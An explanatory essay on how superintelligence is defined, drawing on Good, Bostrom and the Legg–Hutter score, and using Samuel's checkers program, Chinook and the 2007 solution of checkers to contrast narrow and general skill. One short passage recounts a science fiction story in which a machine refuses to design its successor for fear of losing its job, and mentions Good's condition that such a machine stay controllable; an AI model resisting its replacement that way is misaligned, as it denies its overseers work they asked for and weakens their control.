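# Superintelligence as a concept and a goal in AI research, and what checkers programs show about it

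## What superintelligence means and why checkers comes into it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of ability at which a mind, usually imagined as a machine, far outperforms people in almost every kind of intellectual work. Most writers now reuse the wording of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) tentatively defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This definition depends on how well the intellect performs and over how wide a range. In the longer passage that Erler and Müller (2025) quote in *AI as IA*, Bostrom leaves open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would have conscious experience.

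Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines AGI by the ability of the median person and uses ASI (artificial superintelligence) for a system far above that level across domains. A narrow superhuman program is better than any person at one task or a few and has no ability outside them. Examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper excludes both from superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain.

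Checkers, the 8×8 board game that the British call draughts, is the standard illustration of the difference between superintelligence and skill at a single task. An unbeatable checkers program is not a superintelligence if it can do nothing else. It cannot add up a bill or read the rules of checkers. Bostrom makes the same point about chess engines in general: "It plays chess; it can do no other." Writers also often use the example of Fritz, a program that is much better than people at chess but is not a superintelligence because it cannot outperform them at other tasks.

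Checkers is a clearer case than chess because nobody can dispute the machine's mastery. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the program Chinook officially won a world championship match in 1994, and by 2007 researchers knew a way of playing that secures at least a draw from the opening position. Even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a perfect checkers program, so the result would not show the enormous difference between the two players.

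### Good's draughts programs and Good's lizard

People contrasted playing draughts with being intelligent before the word "superintelligence" took on its present use. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good, starts from Alan Turing's question of whether a computer could think. Good had been chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His essay uses draughts twice, once on each side of the argument.

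Speakers at computing symposia in those years liked to repeat that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good thought the cliché had helped explain early machines to newcomers but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play checkers and prove elementary theorems. (Good's notes cite Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program learned to play better than Samuel did.) The essay gives more detail about a geometrical example, in which the task is to prove that if sides OA and OB of a triangle AOB are equal, the two base angles are equal as well. A program compared the triangle with itself read backwards, as BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the two triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good considered some of these machine proofs better than anything the programmers would have thought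 of.

That is fair but limited evidence against the cliché. A program whose output surprises its author has gone beyond the author's ideas on that one subject. Good conceded that the programs had so far produced little original thought.

A page later, Good used draughts to argue the other side. He suspected that clever programming might not be enough and that engineers might have to build something more like a brain, with random-looking networks working in parallel. People would train such a machine much as they bring up a baby, at first by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it as well. But a baby is a very complicated device that took evolution billions of years to produce, with only about a million of those years in human form. Good concluded that the main problem was "perhaps" to give a machine "the latent intelligence of a small lizard, totally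 unable to play draughts".

Good thought the steps after the lizard would be short. A small lizard is handicapped by its small brain, so once engineers had reproduced its latent intelligence, they could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could build a baby Newton "and better". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive development in science", faster than any before it, in which human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

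No such machine existed in 1978. Good had considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he allowed that there might be one. In that case, he thought, people would have to make do with machines that were "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and that also translated languages and produced music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. The main hope for an explosion in the sciences and arts would then be breeding human geniuses.

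The two remarks about draughts are compatible because they concern different questions. The draughts-playing program is evidence against the belief that a machine can never go beyond its programmers. The lizard remark concerns which abilities general intelligence grows out of, and Good did not include draughts among them. He based this on evolutionary time, which is an unreliable measure of difficulty. Natural selection may have spent most of its history on abilities lizards already have, but engineers need not develop abilities in the same order. They wrote draughts programs early on, for example, although the ability to play draughts evolved very late.

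### The ultraintelligent machine

Good tightened the argument three years later. In 1965 Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest follows in a few lines:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person, and could design machines better still.
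3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition all but guarantees the first two steps. The argument therefore depends on the third, which requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. "Unquestionably" is too strong a word for that step. Genewein and colleagues take the feedback loop seriously, but they point out that growth of this sort in finite systems usually slows long before it runs away, and that nobody knows at what point it would slow once AI systems do AI research.

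Good answered two lesser objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead.

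Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he is less sure, writing that the machine's value would be enormous, "although the sign is uncertain", and that the human race might become redundant.

On Good's reasoning, whether a narrow program could start an intelligence explosion depends on which task it is good at. A champion checkers program could not, because it has no skill at designing machines. A program that could do nothing except design better AI systems would also be narrow by any ordinary standard, but it could start the process without meeting the definition of superintelligence.

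Good thought a chess program was worth writing because it was fairly easy to write and could teach researchers something about artificial intelligence. But he worried that a machine could sometimes beat a grandmaster merely by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which he called "a hollow victory". His remedy was to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game. By his count, this gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions, too many for parrot learning to be of much help, and leaves the general principles of chess unchanged. Good was therefore already asking whether a win at a board game reflects ability or memorization in the same paper that gave the field the term "intelligence explosion".

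### From Good's definition to Bostrom's

Bostrom credits Good with perhaps the first statement of the essential scenario, and notes that most of the founders of AI, who expected human-level machines soon, never considered what would come after them. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave an earlier definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and are worse than one human brain at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

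Any such definition has to answer two questions from Genewein and colleagues, "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?" Their answer to the second is far more demanding than Bostrom's. A superintelligence in their sense reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

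| Definition | On what tasks | Compared with whom |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, with no further detail |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Large groups of experts |

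The requirement for breadth has loosened a little, from "all" to "virtually all". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the looser wording with a diagram of an imaginary superintelligence that beats people in 17 of 20 domains. But no version of the requirement would admit a checkers program, whichever humans it is compared with. Without the requirement, even a pocket calculator would count as superintelligent. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom's warnings about AI, accepted this part of the definition and explained that it is needed because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess.

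Some writers also use "superintelligence" for systems that excel only in a particular domain. Erler and Müller, following Bostrom, speak of "domain-specific" superintelligences, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. A checkers champion would be a superintelligence in that sense. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* calls the same systems "savants" and rejects the label "narrow superintelligence" as wordy and a corruption of the original definition. To call a program "superintelligent at chess" is to claim much less than Bostrom's definition requires. "Superhuman" is also used in both senses. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, explains that the book mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably,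 but that people also apply "superhuman" to programs with a single skill.

Narrow programs, AGI and superintelligence are also less neatly ordered than they look. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object that this ordering assumes that every mind can be ranked on a single scale. They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman skill in some areas with subhuman performance in others. Genewein and colleagues keep the terms but accept much of this objection. They write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be well above human level on many tasks from the start.

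### Three questions in one example

People who bring up the unbeatable checkers program are usually arguing about more than the word "superintelligence". Whether the program counts as one depends on the definition, and on Bostrom's it does not. Whether AI researchers are trying to build a general superintelligence depends on what they say, what they work on and what their employers pay for. No fact about checkers can decide that, because a field might produce champion programs for decades with no wish to go further, or might write them as practice for something much larger. What a champion program is evidence of depends on how much it learned, how much its programmers put in by hand, and whether any of its methods work outside the game.

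Good's answers to the three questions were not consistent. He wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. He thought game programs were worth writing for what they reveal about intelligence, but he also suspected that the main problem was to build a machine as intelligent as a lizard, which cannot play games.

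## How the champion checkers programs worked

Checkers programs choose moves by game-tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and the opponent's replies. They can seldom search to the end of the game, so they also need an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position to estimate who is winning. The origin of that formula largely determines what we can learn about intelligence from a strong program. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program in the 1950s and 1960s that adjusted its own formula by playing. Chinook, which a team at the University of Alberta developed from 1989 to 2007, used a formula that people wrote and tuned by hand.

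### Samuel's program

In 1952 Samuel had a working checkers program, and in 1955 he had a version that learned. He showed it on television on February 24, 1956. IBM's president arranged a demonstration for shareholders and correctly predicted that the stock would rise fifteen points, according to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a University of Alberta web page that quotes a 1997 book by Chinook's lead developer, Jonathan Schaeffer. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of playing time to play better than the person who had programmed it.

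Samuel cared more about learning than about checkers. He preferred checkers to chess because the rules are simpler, and he chose not to strengthen the program with standard openings. He saw two ways to build a learning machine. The first was to start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment, which might eventually produce a general-purpose learner. This was close to what Good later had in mind. The second was to design a program to learn one particular thing. Samuel chose the second approach, which was feasible on the computers of the time, though the program would have to be rewritten for each new task.

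Samuel's program began each turn by listing its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. Programmers call a single move by one player a ply. The program usually looked at least three ply ahead and went further if a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means little. It stopped at 20 ply, when it ran out of memory. A move took about 30 seconds.

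At the end of each line of play, the program scored the position by multiplying each of several terms by a weight and adding the results. The main term was the difference in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Other terms measured such things as control of the center, the number of squares a side could move to and whether it still guarded its back row.

The machine assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. It could not simply head for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would try to stop it from getting there. In the following example, which uses invented numbers and only three terms, the machine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

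| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Pieces (weight 10) | Center (weight 2) | Mobility (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | +1 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| A | Second | −1 | +1 | +2 | −6 |
| B | First | 0 | +2 | +1 | 5 |
| B | Second | 0 | +1 | +1 | 3 |

Move A could win a piece, but a sensible opponent would choose the second reply, so A is worth −6. Move B is worth 3, the lower of its two scores. The program plays B, and 3 becomes the "backed-up" score of the position it started from.

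Both of Samuel's learning methods relied on backed-up scores. In the simpler method, which he called rote learning, the program saved the positions it met in play along with these scores. If a later three-ply search reached a saved position whose score also came from a three-ply search, the program was in effect looking six ply ahead. It saved the new score too, so later games could build on it.

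Several early attempts failed because the program had no way to favor moves that brought it closer to winning. Two kings almost always beat one, so a program that only identified winning positions could move its kings around indefinitely without finishing the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly each time the program backed it up by one ply, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. He also had the program erase saved positions that grew too old. A position's age increased as play went on, and the program halved it whenever it used the position again.

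By 1959 Samuel's program had stored about 53,000 positions. It played the opening very well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it "a rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

His second method, which he called learning by generalization, changed the weights in the formula. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments could no longer improve its play. AlphaZero later used self-play on a much larger scale.

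Alpha had to correct its scoring formula using the formula's own scores, because no teacher told it which moves were good. This method can work because a score that comes from looking ahead is usually more reliable than one based only on the current board. On each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the position on its previous turn with the backed-up score of the current position, then changed the weights so that the earlier score would have been closer to the later one.

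In the invented example, suppose that on the machine's previous turn the pieces were level, center control was +1 and mobility was −3. The formula gave that position 2 − 3 = −1. The search now gives +3, so the earlier score was apparently 4 too low. Center control had raised that score and mobility had lowered it, which suggests that center control deserves more weight and mobility less. Raising the weight of center control from 2 to 3 and cutting that of mobility from 1 to 0.5 would give the earlier position 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is closer to the search's score of +3.

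Samuel's program set the weights indirectly. For each term, it kept a running measure of how well the term's sign agreed with the sign of the error, and it set the weights from these correlations. It used 16 of its 38 terms at a time and kept the rest on a reserve list. When a term repeatedly had the lowest correlation, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

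Samuel did not let the program change the term for pieces. Without a fixed term, the program could have made the formula's earlier and later scores agree perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed term also set the program's goal. If Samuel had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces.

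The program improved quickly but erratically in its first 28 games against itself. Samuel then made several changes. One was to make smaller corrections when the score rose unexpectedly, because bad moves by opponents had been misleading the program. In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel judged that the program could now play a better-than-average game. It was good in the middle game and weak in the opening, the reverse of the rote learner. After the first 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner where the single king can hide.

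Samuel's program learned how much each feature of a position mattered, but he had to supply the features. He found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own, and he could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use.

Samuel kept working on the program through the 1960s. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, it also learned from published games by adjusting its criteria until it chose the experts' moves as often as possible. Samuel's 1967 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes an improved version of this book learning and the tables he used to score combinations of features in place of the simple weighted sum.

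The 1967 program also made full use of alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move. In the example above, a program that has already found B to be worth 3 can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −6, without examining the remaining replies. In the best case, pruning lets a program search about twice as deep for the same amount of work. Samuel reported that the program played much better but was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

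### The game against Robert Nealey

Many people already believed that Samuel's program could beat masters. In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing the first anthology of AI research, asked Samuel for its best game. Samuel decided to find it a strong opponent, and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program won their game in 1962.

Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, after IBM's research newsletter had called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, found that he never rose above the class below master, though he called himself a master.

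The game was weak evidence of mastery. Chinook's later analysis, reproduced on the University of Alberta page, rated the position even until Nealey's sixteenth move. Nealey then moved the last piece guarding his back row, which let Samuel's program get a king without giving anything up. Chinook needed to search only eleven ply ahead to find that the move led to a forced loss. Nine moves later, Samuel's program made a bad mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Nealey nevertheless wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending, and that no human had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

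The two played again the following year, in six games by mail that lasted more than five months. Nealey won one and drew five. Samuel then took the program to the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, where each of them played it four times. It lost all eight games. (Schaeffer and Lake date these games to 1965, and the university's page to 1966.)

These defeats did little to correct the impression that the 1962 game had made. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. By the late 1970s, popular magazines were stating as fact that computers were already unbeatable at checkers. Samuel was not responsible for this misunderstanding. In private letters he apologized for it and admitted that he had no idea how to make his program good enough to face the world champion.

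The misunderstanding led most researchers who worked on games to turn to chess. It also affected funding. When Schaeffer met a member of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 and asked why his request had been turned down, the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" The IEEE Computer Society still repeats the exaggeration, describing Nealey as the state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the nation, although IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him only a self-described "checkers master".

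### How Chinook played

Schaeffer's team started Chinook in 1989 to study search in a game simpler than chess. The program searched deeply and used an opening book, an evaluation function and endgame databases.

The opening book was a library of prepared positions, about 60,000 by 1996. Most came from the published literature on checkers, and the team checked every one by computer and found hundreds of mistakes. Such mistakes could lose games. In *Man Versus Machine*, his account of the 1992 championship match, Schaeffer describes a game that Chinook lost after following a weak line from a published manual.

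The team also looked for "cooks", the players' word for new opening moves prepared as a surprise. Before the 1994 match, the computer flagged more than 2,000 possible cooks, and people assessed each one by hand. In eight openings, they found a move that would give Chinook a good chance of beating the champion if the opening came up.

Once a game left the book, Chinook relied on its search. Under tournament conditions it looked at least 19 ply ahead on average, and often 30 or more along important lines. As in Samuel's program, the difficulty was knowing when it was safe to stop and score a position. About half of the gross errors came from one trick, in which a player gives up a checker and then jumps two. Whether the trick works can depend on 28 of the 32 playing squares, and the team repeatedly failed to write rules for it. They finally had the computer work out the answers for eight million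 patterns in advance and store them in a one-megabyte table, using one bit for each. This table and a few simpler patterns removed about three-quarters of the major errors.

Chinook's evaluation function, like Samuel's, was a weighted sum. Schaeffer and Lake describe 25 components, with a separate set of weights for each of four phases of the game. The team chose the components and weights after long discussions with the checkers expert Norman Treloar. The program counted a checker as 100 points. By Schaeffer's rule of thumb, a lead of 50 points was serious and a lead of 75 probably decided the game.

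The team tried to set the weights automatically, with linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms, but hand tuning gave better results. People also corrected the program's errors. After one loss in the 1992 match, the team realized that Chinook underestimated the danger to "loose" checkers, which an enemy king can attack from behind. They discussed what to add to the program that evening, but the addition was not ready by the next day, when the same weakness left Chinook in a lost position. It avoided defeat only because its opponent missed the winning move.

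The endgame databases recorded each position as a win, a loss or a draw, with no estimates. To build them, the team's computers worked backwards from the end of the game. A position with one piece is a win for the side that has it. Best play from a two-piece position leads either to a one-piece position or to endless repetition, which is a draw, so the computers could work out every two-piece result from the one-piece results. They then used the two-piece results to work out the three-piece results, and so on.

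In 1992 Chinook had the results for every position with up to seven pieces and for some with eight. By the 1994 match it had results for 148 billion positions. Whenever its search reached one of them, the program could use the exact result instead of an estimate. In most games it could determine the final result, usually a draw, within the first ten moves.

Identifying a position as a draw does not help a program win. The team therefore programmed Chinook to favor draws in which the opponent had to find difficult moves. This worked in April 1994 in a private test match against Oldbury, by then the official human world champion. Chinook won three games and drew nine. In each of the three wins, it had reported a draw before Oldbury made a mistake.

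Chinook's stored knowledge grew automatically as computers completed more of the databases. The team also saved positions from Chinook's own games whose results the search had proved, which is a little like Samuel's rote learning. But Chinook had no equivalent of Alpha, and it did not change its weights in response to its results.

### The matches against Marion Tinsley

Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, a retired mathematics professor who first won the world title in 1955. In *Chinook*, an eyewitness report on the 1994 match, the mathematician James Propp counted nine losses by Tinsley in more than a thousand tournament games over forty years. Good players draw so often that organizers choose the first three moves of championship games by lot from a list of 144 openings. The players play each chosen opening twice, switching sides.

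| Match | Tinsley's wins | Chinook's wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonton, December 1990 (exhibition) | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| London, August 1992 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| Boston, August 1994 (unfinished) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues reported in *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (1992) that Chinook earned the right to challenge for the title by finishing second to Tinsley at the 1990 U.S. National Open. It was the first program in any game to do so. The American and English checkers federations refused to approve a title match with a machine. Tinsley, who was bored with playing people and wanted the match, resigned his title, and the federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

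The 1992 match was closer than the score suggests. One of Chinook's four losses was a forfeit in a drawn position. But Chinook also had some luck. In the first game its evaluation put Tinsley more than half a checker ahead, and Schaeffer was sure the game was lost. The search then found a way into an ending with three kings and a checker against two kings and two checkers, which Chinook's database listed as a draw. That database was the last one the team had worked on before the match, and it was only 75 percent complete. The team later found errors in some of the databases, including values that had affected this game.

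After the match, the team did not think faster computers would be enough. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that existing brute-force techniques alone could not defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers. For the rematch, the team corrected errors in the evaluation function and gave Chinook a much larger opening book, more endgame positions and a computer with twice as many processors, each five times as fast.

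The rematch began in Boston on August 15, 1994. All six games were draws, and only the second gave either side a real chance of winning. Tinsley made an early mistake in that game, then found the only way to draw. Just before the seventh game he said he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. He resigned the match and the title on August 18, and the following Tuesday his doctors diagnosed cancer. He died in April 1995.

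Chinook won the world title in 1994 by forfeit, in the middle of a level match in which it had not won a game, so it is misleading to say that it "beat the world champion". Over the three matches between them, Tinsley won five games and Chinook won two. Chinook did beat Oldbury, the official human champion, that year in a private test match. AI Impacts is cautious about the Boston result, judging that Chinook was "close to as good as the best player" at the time.

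Chinook may well have been better than Tinsley in 1994, but six draws could not settle the matter. The case for calling it the best player in the world rests on its other results. Tinsley's protégé Don Lafferty challenged for the title straight after the forfeit, and they tied, with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook won the rematch in January 1995 with one win and 31 draws. By 1996 it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world.

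### How the Alberta team solved the game

The Alberta team wanted a program that could never lose, rather than one that almost never lost, and that required a proof. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution:

- A game is ultra-weakly solved when they know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it.
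- It is weakly solved when they also have a strategy that secures the result from the starting position.
- It is strongly solved when they know the result of every possible position.

The Alberta team weakly solved checkers. Their strategy gets at least a draw for either side against any opponent.

Checkers has about 500 billion billion (5 × 10²⁰) possible positions, far too many to examine one by one, but proving that the game is a draw requires only a small fraction of them. A proof that Black can draw must include one good move for Black in each position that arises and cover every reply by White. To show that White can draw, the roles are reversed. In the ideal case, the number of positions to examine falls to roughly the square root of the total.

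For example, suppose Black opens by moving from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies. After one of them, Black must capture, and the resulting position is a proven draw. The team proved that Black gets at least a draw after each of the other six, so this opening guarantees Black at least a draw. They then had to prove only that none of Black's six other opening moves wins, not whether each one draws or loses. They had to examine 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

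Most lines in such a proof would still be much too long to follow to the end of the game. But the computers searching forward from the opening only had to reach a position with ten or fewer pieces, where they could look up the exact result in the endgame databases. By 2005 these covered every such position, about 39 trillion, compressed into 237 gigabytes. That is fewer than one in ten million of all possible positions, but games tend to reach them because a player who can capture must do so, which takes pieces off the board quickly.

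In the forward search, a manager program kept track of the proof and chose which positions to examine next. Solver programs examined those positions on other computers, about 50 on average in the final year. A solver first ran Chinook, usually for about 15 seconds. If Chinook could not prove a result, the solver ran a second search, designed for proofs, for up to 100 seconds.

The manager first built a rough proof using Chinook's hand-tuned scores, treating any position with a high enough score as a win and any with a low enough score as a loss. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until only proven results remained. A bad estimate could therefore waste computing time but could not change the final answer. The team also started the manager with a line of play that human experts considered best for both sides.

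The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. Much of the project's progress came from better hardware. The team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the databases for up to eight pieces, then stopped because the full problem was still too hard. When they resumed in 2001, they recomputed the same databases in a month.

The proof does not give the value of every position, so checkers is not strongly solved. If an opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how to exploit it. The databases record who wins but not how many moves it takes, and one ten-piece position requires 279 ply to force the win. The proof also does not cover all the openings that tournament players may have to start from.

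The solution also does not show how to beat weaker opponents more often. *Checkers Is Solved* argues that a solution would establish once and for all that computers are better than fallible humans. This is correct if "better" means never losing, but a program that treated all draws as equal could finish a tournament behind one that set traps, as Chinook did against Oldbury. Schaeffer and Lake had proposed a fourth level of solution, "ultra-strongly solved", in which the strategy also improves the chances of beating an opponent who makes mistakes.

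A computation that ran on many machines for so many years could also contain errors. The team checked its results for consistency, and other researchers verified some important parts. The team argued that a single error far from the starting position would almost certainly not change the overall result, because the error would have to carry back through dozens of moves without the program finding an alternative. The result agrees with what grandmasters had believed for decades.

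*Checkers Is Solved* presents the work as strong evidence for methods that use a lot of search and little specialized knowledge. That describes the proof better than it describes Chinook, the champion program. The proof could stop wherever it reached a database, so it did not depend on good judgment about the positions in between. In matches against people, Chinook had to choose moves within minutes in positions that its search could not resolve, so it relied heavily on its knowledge of checkers, nearly all of which came from human experts.

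### Learning and winning

Samuel had expected champion programs to develop differently. In May 1977 his program, largely unchanged since 1970, played two games by telephone against a new one that Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott had written at Duke University. *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (Samuel, 1977) explains that the Duke program used as much human knowledge of checkers as its programmers could put into it, while Samuel's had only a list of possibly useful features and examples of good play. The Duke program appeared to be winning both games when time ran out, although later analysis suggested that one might be a draw.

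Samuel thought it too early to say which approach was better, since neither program could beat the best human players. He looked forward to a program that would "beat all comers", and still believed this would require some form of machine learning. But Chinook became champion without it, while Samuel's own program, which learned from experience, never did.

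## The view that superintelligence is general dominance

Chinook's skill did not extend even to a small change in the rules of checkers. In the give-away game, where players try to lose their pieces, its endgame databases would hold the wrong results and its evaluation function would favor the wrong moves, so its programmers would have to rebuild both. A good human player could play passably after hearing the new rule once. Legg and Hutter (2007) similarly argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

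The best argument for making breadth part of the definition of superintelligence is that people value intelligence largely because it helps in situations nobody prepared for. A program can be unbeatable at checkers and still be unable to cope with any such situation.

Breadth also makes the definition harder to satisfy with a shortcut. Some intelligence tests for people include memory and arithmetic problems, which are trivial for a computer, and computers came to play chess well largely through brute-force search. Nobody knows which task will next turn out to have a shortcut. Legg and Hutter point out that a collection of special-purpose programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be of almost no use for anything else. Such tests work on people because a person who does well on them can usually do many other things too, but testers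 have to check a program's other abilities directly.

People who lose to a checkers program are still better than it at everything else, including deciding what to do with it. They would lose that advantage to a system that was better than they are at science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter turned the idea of breadth into a formula. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with. The environment supplies observations and rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. In checkers, the actions are moves, the observation is the board after the opponent's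 reply, and the reward comes with a win. Almost any test fits this description, and a tester can set a new goal just by changing what earns the reward.

One of their examples is a guessing game. The environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads, and a correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, zero or two may be better, and an intelligent agent would notice this after a while and switch. The agent's total reward therefore depends on what it knew at the start and how quickly it learns.

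The Legg–Hutter score adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including its rules for giving reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
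- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Mathematicians call K the Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

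Legg and Hutter had two reasons for giving simpler environments more weight. The first is that equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. Almost everybody continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Test-setters mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same kind of choice all the time. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that tries simple explanations first will do better on average.

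The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is not the same as how hard it is. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the second reason, the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters for the exact scores but much less for the checkers example, as a small calculation shows.

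### A checkers champion and a generalist

Suppose only five tasks exist, with complexities of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 bits, and checkers is one of the 4-bit tasks. A checkers champion scores 1 at checkers and 0 at the other four. A generalist scores 0.6 at all five.

| Task | Complexity | Weight | Champion adds | Generalist adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.075 |
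| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.075 |
| D | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Checkers | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| Total | | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |

The generalist's score is six times the champion's, although it would lose to the champion at checkers. Its lead does not depend on Occam's razor, because if all five tasks counted equally, the generalist would still average 0.6 and the champion 0.2. The champion scores higher only if checkers carries more than 60 percent of the total weight.

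Real checkers would need a much longer description than four bits. If the shortest program for it ran to 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and perfect play would add no more than that to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would likewise score very low, lower than a simple program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. That program would play chess badly, but it could learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

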